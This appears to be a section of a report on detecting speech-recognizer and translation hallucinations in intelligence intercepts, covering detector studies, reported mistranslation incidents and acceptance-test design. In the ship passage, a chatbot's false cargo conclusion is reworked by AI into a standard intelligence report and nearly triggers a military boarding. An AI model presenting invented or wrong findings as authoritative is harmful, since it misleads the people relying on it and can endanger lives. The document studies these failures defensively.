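When the source gives a model little information, a second run may produce different words. Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's inventions by comparing runs. The runs need to differ in some way, because a model that always picks the most probable word will repeat its inventions exactly from the same input. An operator can allow some randomness in word choice, or cut the recording at slightly different points, and then flag any phrase that appears in only some of the runs.

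This check fails on stock phrases, because Whisper may write "thank you" for noise on every run. Searching for known phrases doesn't solve the problem either. Jasiński and colleagues searched the HALAS transcripts for phrases from Barański's list and got an AUC of 53.8%, barely better than guessing.

Comparing the output with a different model's is a stronger check. HALAS gives a rough idea of how well this works, because Barański and colleagues chose its clips mostly from segments where seven recognizers disagreed. The clips were about 6% of all the segments, and annotators found that Whisper large-v3 had invented text in nearly a quarter of the clips. That precision is respectable, but nobody checked the other 94% of segments, so the recall is unknown.

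Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models can invent the same text. All seven recognizers invented thirteen of the same words and phrases, including "okay", "thank you" and "you know". The lists of inventions from the three standard versions of Whisper were also very similar (above 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical), while the list from Nvidia's Parakeet differed most from the others. The second model should therefore come from a different developer.

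Two models disagree almost everywhere on bad audio. Even a rule that flags a phrase only when the other model outputs nothing in its place would raise many false alarms on the Chicago police recordings, because Parakeet left out 28 of every 100 words.

### Checks against the recording

Some detectors compare the text with the audio. The most direct method is to run a voice activity detector after transcription and flag any words placed where nobody was speaking. This only marks text for checking, whereas running the detector before transcription can permanently remove whispered speech. The method needs reliable word timestamps. Whisper generates its timestamps along with its text, so an invented sentence can be given a time when somebody was speaking.

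Speech rate is another simple check. If Whisper transcribes 0.8 seconds of static as "I'm not sure what I'm doing here", it has produced 32 characters at a rate of 40 a second, while ordinary English conversation runs at roughly 15. The check misses invented text spread over a long silence. The normal rate also varies between languages and scripts, so an operator has to set a separate limit for each.

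Forced alignment uses separate software to find where each word of the transcript best fits the recording and to score that fit. Words that nobody spoke should score poorly, but the software has to place every word somewhere, and an invented word can fit mumbling or noise tolerably well.

Jasiński and colleagues measured these checks on HALAS. Of the six reference-free measures they tested, characters per second did best, with an AUC of 68.2%. A score for how natural the text was, from the older language model GPT-2, had an AUC of 66.0%, and alignment had 60.8%. A classifier with access to all six reached an F1 of 37.7%. Such checks need very little computing power and catch absurd cases, but they miss most inventions of a few words.

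### The model's internal state

A speech recognizer's internal state can indicate whether a recording contains speech, even when the transcript does not. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) describes a test with 400 recordings of speech and 400 non-speech recordings for which Whisper had also written coherent words. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart from the state of Whisper's decoder.

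Jasiński and colleagues trained a small neural network to read the decoder's state at each step of a transcript and predict whether the transcript contained invented text. The network did much better than the other detectors that worked without a reference.

| Detector | F1 on HALAS |
|---|---|
| Whisper's own three scores | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reading only the transcript | 32.8% |
| Speech rate, alignment and other simple measures | 37.7% |
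| State of Whisper's decoder | 62.1% |

The last detector had a recall of 66.7% and a precision of 58.1%. Its figures imply that about 15% of the test clips contained inventions and that it wrongly flagged about 8.6% of the rest. If 1% of 100,000 segments contained inventions, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 9,100 segments. Only 667 of those (7%) would contain inventions, and it would miss another 333 that did. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the researchers chose the HALAS clips for their difficulty and ordinary speech should cause fewer false alarms. The method also requires enough labeled examples to train on and direct access to the model, which commercial transcription services normally don't give.

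Attention weights offer a similar signal in recognizers built on language models. When such a model transcribes correctly, some of its attention heads move steadily through the recording as it produces words. When it invents text, their attention tends to fall back to the start of the recording. The study of attention maps used recordings from the European Parliament to train classifiers on this pattern and on the share of attention that goes to the audio.

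The classifiers worked well on additional parliamentary speech but less reliably on phone calls. For Qwen2-Audio, they flagged between 67% and 79% of the telephone transcripts, although only 20.6% counted as hallucinated. For another model, Voxtral, a similar classifier flagged 27%, when 15.8% were hallucinated. The Qwen2-Audio classifiers still ranked the calls fairly well by likelihood of hallucination, which suggests that the threshold was the main problem. A service should therefore set the threshold on its own recordings, even if it uses somebody else's detector.

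Direct translation from speech is harder to check. Classifiers trained on transcription flagged 84% to 90% of translations, although the study counted only 5% as hallucinated. Classifiers trained on translation flagged far fewer but caught at most 29% of the hallucinated ones. This is another reason to transcribe first and translate afterward.

### Changing the internal state

Two studies from 2026 alter Whisper's internal state to prevent invented text as well as detect it. In June, Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the encoder's lists of numbers as a much longer list that is mostly zeros. For large-v3, each list grows from 1,280 numbers to 10,240, of which only 50 are nonzero at a time. Each number in the longer list is supposed to stand for one recognizable feature of the sound.

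The researchers trained a classifier to find the features that separate clips on which Whisper invents text from clips it correctly rejects. They then shifted the ten most informative features away from invention and converted the result back into a form the decoder could use. This cut the rate of invention on non-speech clips from 86.88% to 27.33%, counting every clip that passed Whisper's own silence check as an invention.

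The same setting made transcripts of real speech less accurate. The word error rate on clear English audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and the character error rate on a set of Mandarin recordings rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. The researchers think the Mandarin result is partly because the autoencoder was trained without Chinese speech. A service that tested this method only in English could miss severe errors it causes in another language.

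In September, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala published a method that works on the decoder. They ran Whisper on 1,200 clips without speech and compared the decoder's state when it invented text with its state when it correctly wrote nothing. Most of the difference lay along a few directions. For large-v3, they removed the part of the state that lay along four of them:

h′ = h − α (h Bᵀ) B

where h is the decoder's state, B contains the four directions and α sets the strength of the change. This raises Whisper's own estimate that nobody is speaking, so its silence check rejects more of the clips. In the gated version, the software makes the change only if a first pass puts the chance of no speech at 5% or more.

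The table gives results for large-v3. The first column is an average over three sets of non-speech clips, and the other two show the range over two sets of English audiobooks.

| Method | Non-speech clips with text | Real speech rejected | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 47.2% | 0–0.04% | 4.1–5.9% |
| Change applied to every clip | 0.85% | 10.5–11.5% | 13.0–13.1% |
| Gated change | 4.1% | 1.4–2.9% | 6.2–6.6% |
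| Ordinary voice detector first | 5.2% | 0% | 2.7–4.7% |

The ordinary voice detector comes close to the gated method on noise and does better on speech, so it is the better first choice unless it performs badly on a service's own recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest that an operator keep rejected segments for review, which would reduce the harm from any method in the table. Like most work on Whisper's internals, both studies tested for invented text only on clips without speech.

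### Comparing a translation with its source

Software can compare a translation with its source even when nobody available can read the source language. A multilingual model such as LaBSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences that mean the same thing in different languages get similar lists. The software compares the two lists with the same formula that diarization uses for voices, and flags the pair if their similarity is below a limit such as 0.80. A detached translation should score low. But if the source says "The trucks reach the bridge at 0400" and the translation says "at 0500", the pair will score almost as high as a correct translation would, because the rest of the sentence matches.

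Another approach measures how much the translation depended on the source. In its simplest form, the score is

dependence = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

where p(y | x) is the probability of the English given the source and p(y) is its probability as ordinary English. If the source only doubles the probability of a sentence, the sentence probably came from the model's general knowledge of English. A correct translation of an unusual message may be thousands of times more probable with the source than without it. Common phrases score low even when they are right, so this check is weak for greetings and thanks.

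In 2022 David Dale and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which traces the contribution of each source word through the layers of the translation model. They found that the model's internal workings "alone do well, sentence similarity even better", as the title of their paper puts it. In 2023 the same group released HalOmi, a collection of human-labeled translations in 18 directions. Tests on it showed that conclusions about detectors drawn from a single language pair largely failed to hold for the others.

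Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, compared three detectors on translation into English from Sinhala, a low-resource language of Sri Lanka. They created errors by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites and exchanging subjects with objects, and by having a translation model rewrite sentences at random. LaBSE had an AUC of 88.2%, and the translation model's own probability had an AUC of 88.0%. The third detector, which they trained on such errors and which reads the Sinhala and English together, had an AUC of 97.2%.

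The trained detector clearly used the source, since it flagged 4.5% of correct translations when given the right Sinhala sentence and 100% when given a different one. But a version trained without any Sinhala still had an AUC of 85.0%, which means many of the artificial errors were visible in the English alone, whereas real inventions will often read more smoothly.

Results on real output are harder to interpret because nobody checked which of the detector's alarms were right. Eight systems each translated 1,485 Sinhala sentences, and the detector flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. At a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, it would flag about 67 of 1,485 perfect translations. The system with 51 alarms may therefore have made no such errors, or the detector may have missed them. Inspection suggested that some false alarms came from synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", and from pronouns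 that English grammar requires but spoken Sinhala leaves out.

### Quality estimation and language models as judges

Quality estimation uses only the source and the output to predict how good a translation is. Older systems are neural networks trained on human ratings, while newer ones prompt a large language model to give a score or list the errors. Both are designed mainly to rate overall quality, so a long sentence with a single wrong name may still get a high score.

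*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models used as judges did well at comparing whole translation systems, but did worse on individual segments than standard metrics that had a reference translation. Finding the exact errors without missing too many or raising too many false alarms was still difficult with every method.

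For secret material, it matters whether a judge can run on a service's own computers. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems very competitively, while marking errors and suggesting corrections in the same step. The October 2026 findings of the WMT evaluation task, cited in *Hy-MT3*, are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Privacy is therefore no longer a strong reason to go without a judge, but a judge that ranks systems well won't necessarily flag the right sentences.

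A judge also needs a threshold score below which it flags a segment. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered a judge based on GPT-5.4 in the 2026 competition, which included a task of separating error-free segments from faulty ones. They knew that the organizers had changed how people rated the translations, so a threshold tuned on the previous year's data might no longer fit. They therefore chose a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved, even if another prompt scored slightly higher at its best threshold. An intelligence service could sensibly do the same, because its traffic also changes.

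### Why translating back can hide an error

An analyst who can't read the source can translate the English back into the original language and compare the two versions. This can expose a translation completely detached from the source, but it misses mistakes that are reversed when the text is translated back. For example, if a translator turns the Russian robot Uran-6 into "uranium 6", translating that back gives *uran* again, so the text matches the original and the wrong translation appears correct.

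The return translator may also drop an odd phrase or replace it with a more common one, which can remove the invention before anyone compares the texts. It can add its own mistakes, especially in rare languages, which models translate into less reliably than out of, so a mismatch may be a false alarm. The check starts from the transcript, so it can't reveal words that the speech recognizer invented.

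### Low-resource languages

Checks against the recording should degrade least when a language is rare, because a voice detector works without recognizing the words. The other checks depend on models trained on the language, and often on people who can label examples in it.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that language models were less accurate at question answering in low-resource languages, but that the detectors checking their answers lost much less accuracy. Detectors that used the model's internal state were steadier than those that used only its text. The study suggests that a yes-or-no decision is easier than choosing every word of an answer. These results may not carry over to translation, where a detector has to interpret the source sentence to detect that a clause has no basis in it.

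Translation results are less reassuring. Lavie and colleagues describe robustness across languages as a major challenge for every part of their evaluation. In the Sinhala tests, the translation model's own probability became less informative as the systems improved. For the better systems, this probability had little relation to the trained detector's alarms, so the remaining errors were largely ones to which the models had assigned high probability.

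Testing a detector is difficult too. Garland and Berger had no rated translations into Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, and neither of them speaks it. They took 2,000 sentences, assumed that half were correct, and damaged the rest with random punctuation errors, omissions, extra words and pieces of the source text. They say this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. A detector could do well on this test and still miss fluent invented clauses, which are much harder to detect than random extra words. A few hundred real translations checked by a linguist would be more informative than thousands of artificial examples.

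### Combining detectors

Two detectors can do much better than one if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 100,000 segments with 1,000 inventions, the service might have two detectors, each with 90% recall and 5% false alarms. It could send a segment to a linguist only when both flag it, or whenever either does.

In the table, "independent" means that the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. "Correlated" means that the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms and catches 95% of the inventions the first one catches.

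| Rule | Segments flagged | Real inventions | Precision | Inventions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5,850 | 900 | 15% | 100 |
| Both flag it, independent | 1,058 | 810 | 77% | 190 |
| Both flag it, correlated | 3,330 | 855 | 26% | 145 |
| Either flags it, independent | 10,643 | 990 | 9% | 10 |
| Either flags it, correlated | 8,370 | 945 | 11% | 55 |

If the detectors are independent, requiring both to flag a piece of text cuts the linguists' work by more than 80%. If their errors are correlated, the reduction is only 43%, and the "either" rule misses 55 inventions instead of 10.

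Different detectors tend to miss the same inventions. Jasiński and colleagues compared three detectors on HALAS. One based on text measures caught about 74% of the inventions, one based on a language model caught about 51%, and one based on Whisper's internal state caught about 67%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed about 4% of the inventions, but they missed 12%. Nearly all of these were single short words such as "was" or "The". Noise, dialect and very short remarks are difficult for many detectors, and models trained on similar web text behave alike in some ways.

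When the researchers combined the text detector with the internal-state detector, precision rose to 71.0%, from 58.1% for the internal-state detector alone, with almost the same recall. But the text detector needed a correct transcript for comparison, so this result doesn't apply to fresh intercepts.

Adding a weak detector can also make a good one worse. In the Sinhala tests, the trained detector had an F1 of 96.3% on its own. Giving half the weight to the translator's probability and LaBSE lowered this to 92.7%, and the best mix the researchers found gave the translator's probability no weight.

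A sensible combination uses different kinds of checks, such as a voice detector, a recognizer from another developer and, for translations, a comparison of meaning. Linguists can use the results to rank segments by suspicion, then work down from the most suspect as time allows. They also need to check a random sample of the segments that no detector flagged, to estimate how many inventions the detectors miss. The missed inventions are likely to include the most plausible ones.

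## What has happened when machine output was relied on

Most of the public evidence about relying on machine output comes from four news stories. Two involve mistranslations from Arabic, one involves an internal audit of Arabic-language software, and one involves a chatbot's false conclusion about a ship's cargo. The stories show how wrong text gets past the people who are supposed to check it, but none of them shows invented words in an intercept leading to a strike.

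### A grip or a payment

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) story, reports that the Israeli military transcribes and translates phone calls, texts and audio messages on Microsoft's cloud service, and can then compare the results with its own targeting systems. An intelligence officer told AP that wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew had contributed to targeting mistakes he had witnessed. This is the most serious claim in the story but also the vaguest, because AP doesn't report how many mistakes he saw or what came of them.

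A longer version of the Associated Press story describes an error with an Arabic word that means both "payment" and the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube. The machine chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation didn't notice at first. The officer, who was there only by chance, caught the error. He said it could have added people who were talking about payments to target lists.

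AP does not print the Arabic word, but the root *q-b-ḍ* covers both gripping something and collecting money, so the story is plausible. The error was a substitution, since the software picked the wrong meaning of a word that was in the source. AP does not say which software it was, when this happened or how many conversations were affected, and it does not report that anyone was put on a target list as a result.

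The Israeli military told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, and any intelligence used to identify a target. In this case someone did review the translation, but nearly missed the error. AP doesn't explain why. The reviewer may have read the Hebrew first, and someone who has just read "grip" has little reason to object to it on seeing an Arabic word that can mean "grip".

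The officer also described an error involving a spreadsheet rather than a conversation. The spreadsheet had the Arabic title "finals" and was attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high school students from one area of Gaza, and the system had misidentified the students as potential militants. He said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating item in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he hadn't caught the mistake. A mistranslated title may have contributed, but AP's account establishes only that software misjudged what the document was.

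AP also mentions that OpenAI's Whisper can make up text that nobody said, but does not connect this with the targeting mistakes. The company data AP reviewed showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but not which OpenAI models were used.

The same caution applies to a November 2023 airstrike in southern Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. AP's story on the strike does not link the deaths to a transcript or a translation. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake, and an intelligence officer said the error could have happened at any point, for example if faulty information had flagged the wrong residence. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

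### An audit and unlabeled reports

In late 2024, during the war in Gaza, The Washington Post reported on Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the AI systems that process Arabic were inaccurate and failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. The Post also described an audit, possibly the same one, which found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been.

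The military found this problem through its own testing, which is more reassuring than finding it by chance. But The Post does not name the tools, give an error rate, or say whether anyone fixed them. A system that misunderstands slang may miss a threat or mistake a joke for one, and it is unclear which of these errors the tools made.

The Post also found that individual analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether people or AI systems had produced the intelligence. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official said, adding that even the person preparing a report might not have known the difference.

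An intelligence official told The Post that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems. That rule is sound, but an officer who doesn't know that a quotation came from a speech recognizer and a machine translator also doesn't know that there is a recording to check.

### A greeting taken for a threat

In the clearest case of harm, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook in October 2017 with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, attributes the mistake to the police's reliance on the automatic translation.

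Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a report in the newspaper Haaretz that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and then released him, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The accounts don't identify who noticed the error.

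The photo made things worse. It showed the man smiling beside a bulldozer, with a cup of coffee and a cigarette, at a building site in an Israeli settlement. Madhyamam's *Facebook's automatic translate lands Palestinian man in jail* reports that the police considered the false translation together with the bulldozer, a type of vehicle that attackers had used before. The police may have felt that they had two pieces of evidence, but the picture of a builder at work was threatening only to someone who had already read the mistranslated caption.

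No explanation of the mistranslation is fully satisfying. Madhyamam relays a claim from The Times of Israel that the colloquial greeting differs from "hurt them" by a single letter. If so, the software confused two real words. Language Log, a blog by linguists, found the explanation in Haaretz puzzling. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* reports that Facebook had announced its move to neural translation that August. A neural system could have produced a translation detached from the source text, but the public accounts don't show that this happened.

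The text was a public post, not an intercept, and any Arabic speaker could have read it in seconds. Without an Arabic speaker to check it, the police could not tell that the Hebrew translation was wrong.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes the most dangerous of the four cases, which did not involve translation as far as anyone has reported. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air.

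Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the sequence of events from CNN's reporting:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
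4. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

CNN reported this as faulty analysis of a manifest, not as a translation error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination and the conclusion made up. That may be right, but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have misjudged a real item on the manifest, such as ordinary industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses, or it may have invented one. The public accounts also omit the manifest's language and whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

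Accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but in CNN's account the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the mistake. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the information about the manifest, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, responsible for forces in the region, did not immediately respond either. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before, but it gives no details.

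### Mistranslation and invention

On the available evidence, the payment error and the "good morning" arrest are cases of mistranslation, although they are usually grouped with hallucination. The difference affects what a service can do after it finds an error.

A mistranslation of an ambiguous word is likely to recur. If software turns "payment" into "grip" in one call, it may well do so in the next hundred, and an analyst could think a whole network of people is discussing launchers. This is more dangerous than a single error but easier to trace, because once someone notices the mistake, a search of the Arabic text for that word will find the other affected conversations. Invented sentences usually can't be found this way because their wording varies. Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" can be, but they seldom incriminate anyone.

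None of the four stories shows invented words in an intercept leading to a strike, or even to an arrest. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of short recordings in the 2023 test, so services that run similar software on millions of calls very likely have invented text in their files. The public record doesn't show whether any such text has hurt someone.

Such a case might not come to light. AP's sources said it is extremely hard to tell when AI has enabled an error, because militaries use it along with so many other kinds of intelligence. An investigator who suspected that content had been invented would also need the original recording and someone who understood it. In the four stories, by contrast, people could recognize the error from an Arabic word, a list of students, a Facebook post or a second look at the basis of a report.

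### How a wrong line leads to action

An analyst who starts from search results will meet invented threats far more often than the overall rate suggests, because a keyword search picks out every transcript that contains the word, including those in which the word is an error. In the 2023 test of Whisper, about 0.23% of the transcripts contained invented violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. At that rate, a million speech segments of similar length would produce about 2,300 transcripts with such inventions. If 500 of the million segments contained genuine threats, a search for threatening language could return more than four false hits for every real one. That ratio is an upper limit, since not all of the inventions were violent and OpenAI has since updated the model.

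A correct translation can also cause false hits. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, or watermelon, as code for a bomb, according to one of The Post's sources, and the system couldn't distinguish coded conversations from ones about fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" the source asked. An analyst who has skipped hundreds of conversations about fruit may also skip one about a bomb.

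If a machine translation turns a threat into small talk, the analyst marks it "nothing to report" and nobody looks at it again. None of the four stories contains a clear example, but that is to be expected even if such errors are common, because normally nobody notices them. A false alarm eventually reaches someone who knows it is wrong, such as the arrested man himself. Public cases therefore probably understate the harm from missed messages more than any other kind.

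Two former senior commanders told The Post that an intense focus on AI was a significant reason why the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 caught Israel off guard. Their example is an experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time. In that instance the intelligence had been found and understood, and the failure came afterward. It would therefore be wrong to cite the attack as a case of reliance on invented machine output.

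An error can last longer once software attaches it to a person's name. In the system AP describes, a person's profile shows the time of each intercepted call and the names and numbers of those on it. Hearing the original audio or seeing a translated transcript takes an extra step, which an officer in a hurry may skip. AP's source worried about young officers, some under 20, who had to find targets quickly.

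Software may also turn a transcribed or translated line into a score. Lavender, an Israeli program, scores people by how likely they are to be militants. An officer told AP that the ranking draws on intercepted phone calls, among other things, and The Post reports that being named in Hamas files could raise a score. Vision-language models have added names to lists when reading old documents, so an invented name on a captured roster could in principle raise a real person's score, and someone who saw only the score could not tell that the name was invented. No source reports that this has happened.

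Later checks may not catch errors in machine output. The Post reports that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that in some cases troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Checking a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours, and the shortest checks would be too brief to listen to a ten-minute call in full.

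Visible roughness in machine output can alert readers to possible errors. In the ship case, the second use of AI removed that warning by putting the chatbot's conclusion into the format that commanders were used to trusting. The Post's unlabeled reports had a similar effect without a chatbot. As far as the accounts show, neither case involved a machine transcript, but the same could happen with one. An uncertain phrase in a recording could become a definite sentence in translation and then a finding in a report, looking more reliable at each step.

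People may also be reluctant to challenge a finished product. Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told AP that some people might be too lazy to check for themselves, while others might be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong.

### Whether machines can replace linguists

According to The Post, Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, concluded in a book he wrote during a 2019 sabbatical that AI could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. Under Sariel and other leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and put more emphasis on engineering. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

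Israeli military intelligence is shifting its emphasis from technology to human language skills. Ynet's *'Machines can't replace people'* reports that Lt. Col. H., who heads the language school and commands the military's signal intelligence field, concluded from Gaza that technology can't replace people in language work. JNS reports that the Intelligence Directorate admitted it had "not been good enough" in culture, language and Islam, and extended its training requirements to staff in technical roles. The Jerusalem Post reports a target of training half of all intelligence personnel in Arabic by the end of the following year. The Japan Times describes plans to rely less on technology and to build up knowledge of Yemeni, Iraqi and Gazan dialects.

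This evidence is striking because it comes from a service that had invested heavily in AI, but it is not a measurement. The head of a language school has an interest in training more linguists, and the October 2023 failure had causes that better translation would not have removed.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay argues more broadly against replacing people with AI. It concedes that AI beats people on quantity, speed and cost, but not on quality. It also argues that having people correct machine drafts, as the European Union does, is too slow for a military campaign, since a sentence can need as many as three corrections. Some meaning also isn't in the words. In one of the essay's examples, an Israeli interrogator believed a suspect because of an Arabic hand gesture. Reading gestures matters less for recorded phone calls, which contain none.

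Some of the essay's evidence is old. It says machine translation was sometimes "fatally flawed" during the Bosnian War of the 1990s, but the systems used then had little in common with the models of 2026. The essay also describes how local interpreters in the Vietnam War deliberately changed what they translated to avoid upsetting their American employers. It uses this to argue for training soldiers as linguists instead of hiring locals, but the interpreters' behavior is also a reason to keep recordings of interpreted conversations, so that a second person can check the translation.

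Officials who defend these tools argue that there is too much material and too little time, and rarely claim that machines translate better than good linguists. The Jerusalem Post reports that US officials told CNN that AI speeds up battlefield decisions and that the country must not fall behind China. A developer of Israeli military systems says in Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* that the military adds AI where people couldn't work at the same scale, and that it "does not replace people entirely". The Israeli military told AP and The Post that its tools make the intelligence process more accurate. A former senior Israeli officer went further in The Jerusalem Post, calling the accusation of faulty data and flawed algorithms "a lie" and arguing that AI helps to distinguish civilians from terrorists.

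The volume of intercepts is a convincing reason to use machines for sorting, since no service could hire enough linguists to listen to everything it collects. People can die because a threat went untranslated, just as they can because one was mistranslated. But volume is a much weaker reason to rely on machine output when someone is about to act. Mimran told AP that reviewing a single airstrike used to take up to 20 people a day or more, and that the military now approves hundreds a week. If it approves 500 a week and a linguist spends an hour on the decisive intercept for each, starting with the recording, the work would take 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time linguists. Even at ten hours per strike, it would take 125 linguists.

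## Testing a system before its output is used without a linguist

Even if a service's linguists check the intercept behind every strike, its analysts will read far more machine output that no linguist sees. Before relying on that output, the service can run an acceptance test, a trial that shows whether a system is good enough for a particular use. There appears to be no published procedure for testing systems on intercepts, but ordinary sampling methods and the research on invented text suggest most of the steps.

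### Drawing the sample

The test material should come from the unit's own traffic, because invention rates depend heavily on the recordings. The testers list the languages and dialects, the channels (mobile phone, HF radio, hidden microphone) and the types of speaker, including children and people speaking a second language. They then draw items at random from each combination, because operators who pick "typical" calls by hand will probably pick clear ones.

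Testers have to draw the test sample before any filtering. Once a speech detector or keyword search has removed items, a test on the rest can't show what that step lost.

Each group needs its own result. Suppose 90% of a unit's segments come from phone calls, and 0.2% of those contain inventions, while the other 10% come from radio, and 5% of those contain inventions. The overall rate is 0.68%, which greatly understates the rate for an analyst who reads only radio traffic.

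The sample also needs items with nothing to transcribe, such as empty radio channels, hold music, engine noise and pages too stained to read. The correct output is either no text or an "unintelligible" mark. These items are quick to score, but they need a separate score because a large batch of them could hide how the system performs on speech.

The developer must not see the sample. Similarly, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI systems, requires an independent test set that shares no items with the training data and that testers keep from developers. The set must be "operationally representative" and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs".

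### Making the references

Two linguists separately transcribe and translate every item, marking what they can't make out. Neither sees the machine's text, since a suggested transcript can change what a listener hears.

The testers then measure how much the two linguists disagree. If they differ on about a quarter of the words, as transcribers of Chicago police radio did, an error rate of 27% doesn't show that the machine is worse than a person.

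Overall agreement between linguists is a poor measure for inventions because inventions are rare. Suppose two linguists each find inventions in three of 300 segments, with no segment in common. They agree on 98% of the segments even though they agree on none of the inventions. A more useful measure is the number of inventions both linguists found, divided by the number that at least one of them found.

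A third linguist can settle disputes, again by listening before reading. A phrase in the machine's text counts as invented if it is in neither reference and the third linguist doesn't hear it. If one of the three linguists heard something like it, the testers can record the phrase as disputed and report the result with and without such cases.

### Counting errors

Word error rate is still useful for comparing a system with published results, but the decision should rest on separate counts:

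- inventions that would change what a reader does, such as an extra name or threat
- other inventions, such as a stray "okay"
- critical errors in words that somebody did say, including a missing "not" or the wrong speaker
- failures that any reader can see, such as loops and refusals

Testers who report how often segments contain invented text also need to state the segment length, because a rate that looks small for ten seconds of speech can mean that most long calls contain some invented text.

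### How many segments a test needs

If a system's true invention rate is p and the segments are independent, the chance of finding no inventions in n segments is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't reasonably rule out:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Finding no invented content in 300 test segments shows only that the system's rate of invention is probably below 1% of segments. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% takes 3,000 segments with no inventions, or more if any are found. These figures come from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at about three divided by the number of segments tested when none contains an invention.

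| Inventions found | Segments needed to show a rate below 1% | Segments needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 segments with inventions in every million.

A small test can also reject a good system. A system that invents text in 0.5% of segments meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of processing 300 segments without an invention. Testers should therefore choose a sample large enough that a system can pass with a few inventions, and fix its size in advance so that nobody can stop the test when the results look favorable.

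The formula also assumes independence, and segments from the same call share a voice, a line and often a topic. A common correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of segments from each call and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 30 segments from each of ten calls and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 segments are worth only about 77, and finding no inventions shows a rate below 3.9%. One segment from each of 300 calls would be much better.

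Linguists' time limits the size of the test. Three thousand ten-second segments contain a little over eight hours of audio. If transcribing and translating takes 20 times as long as the recording, two linguists who each work through all of it need about 333 hours in total. A service could spare that time for its main language but hardly for 20 dialects. For a rare dialect, it may have to settle for showing only that the rate is below 1%.

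### Testing the whole chain

Separate scores for each stage can make a system look better than it is. Suppose speech recognition leaves 90% of items free of critical errors, speaker labeling 95% and translation 90%. If the errors are independent, the share of items that pass all three is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 77%

so nearly one item in four contains a critical error. If the errors all fell on different items, 75% would pass, and if they fell on the same bad recordings as far as possible, 90% would. For 95% of items to pass three equally good, independent stages, each stage would have to reach 98.3%.

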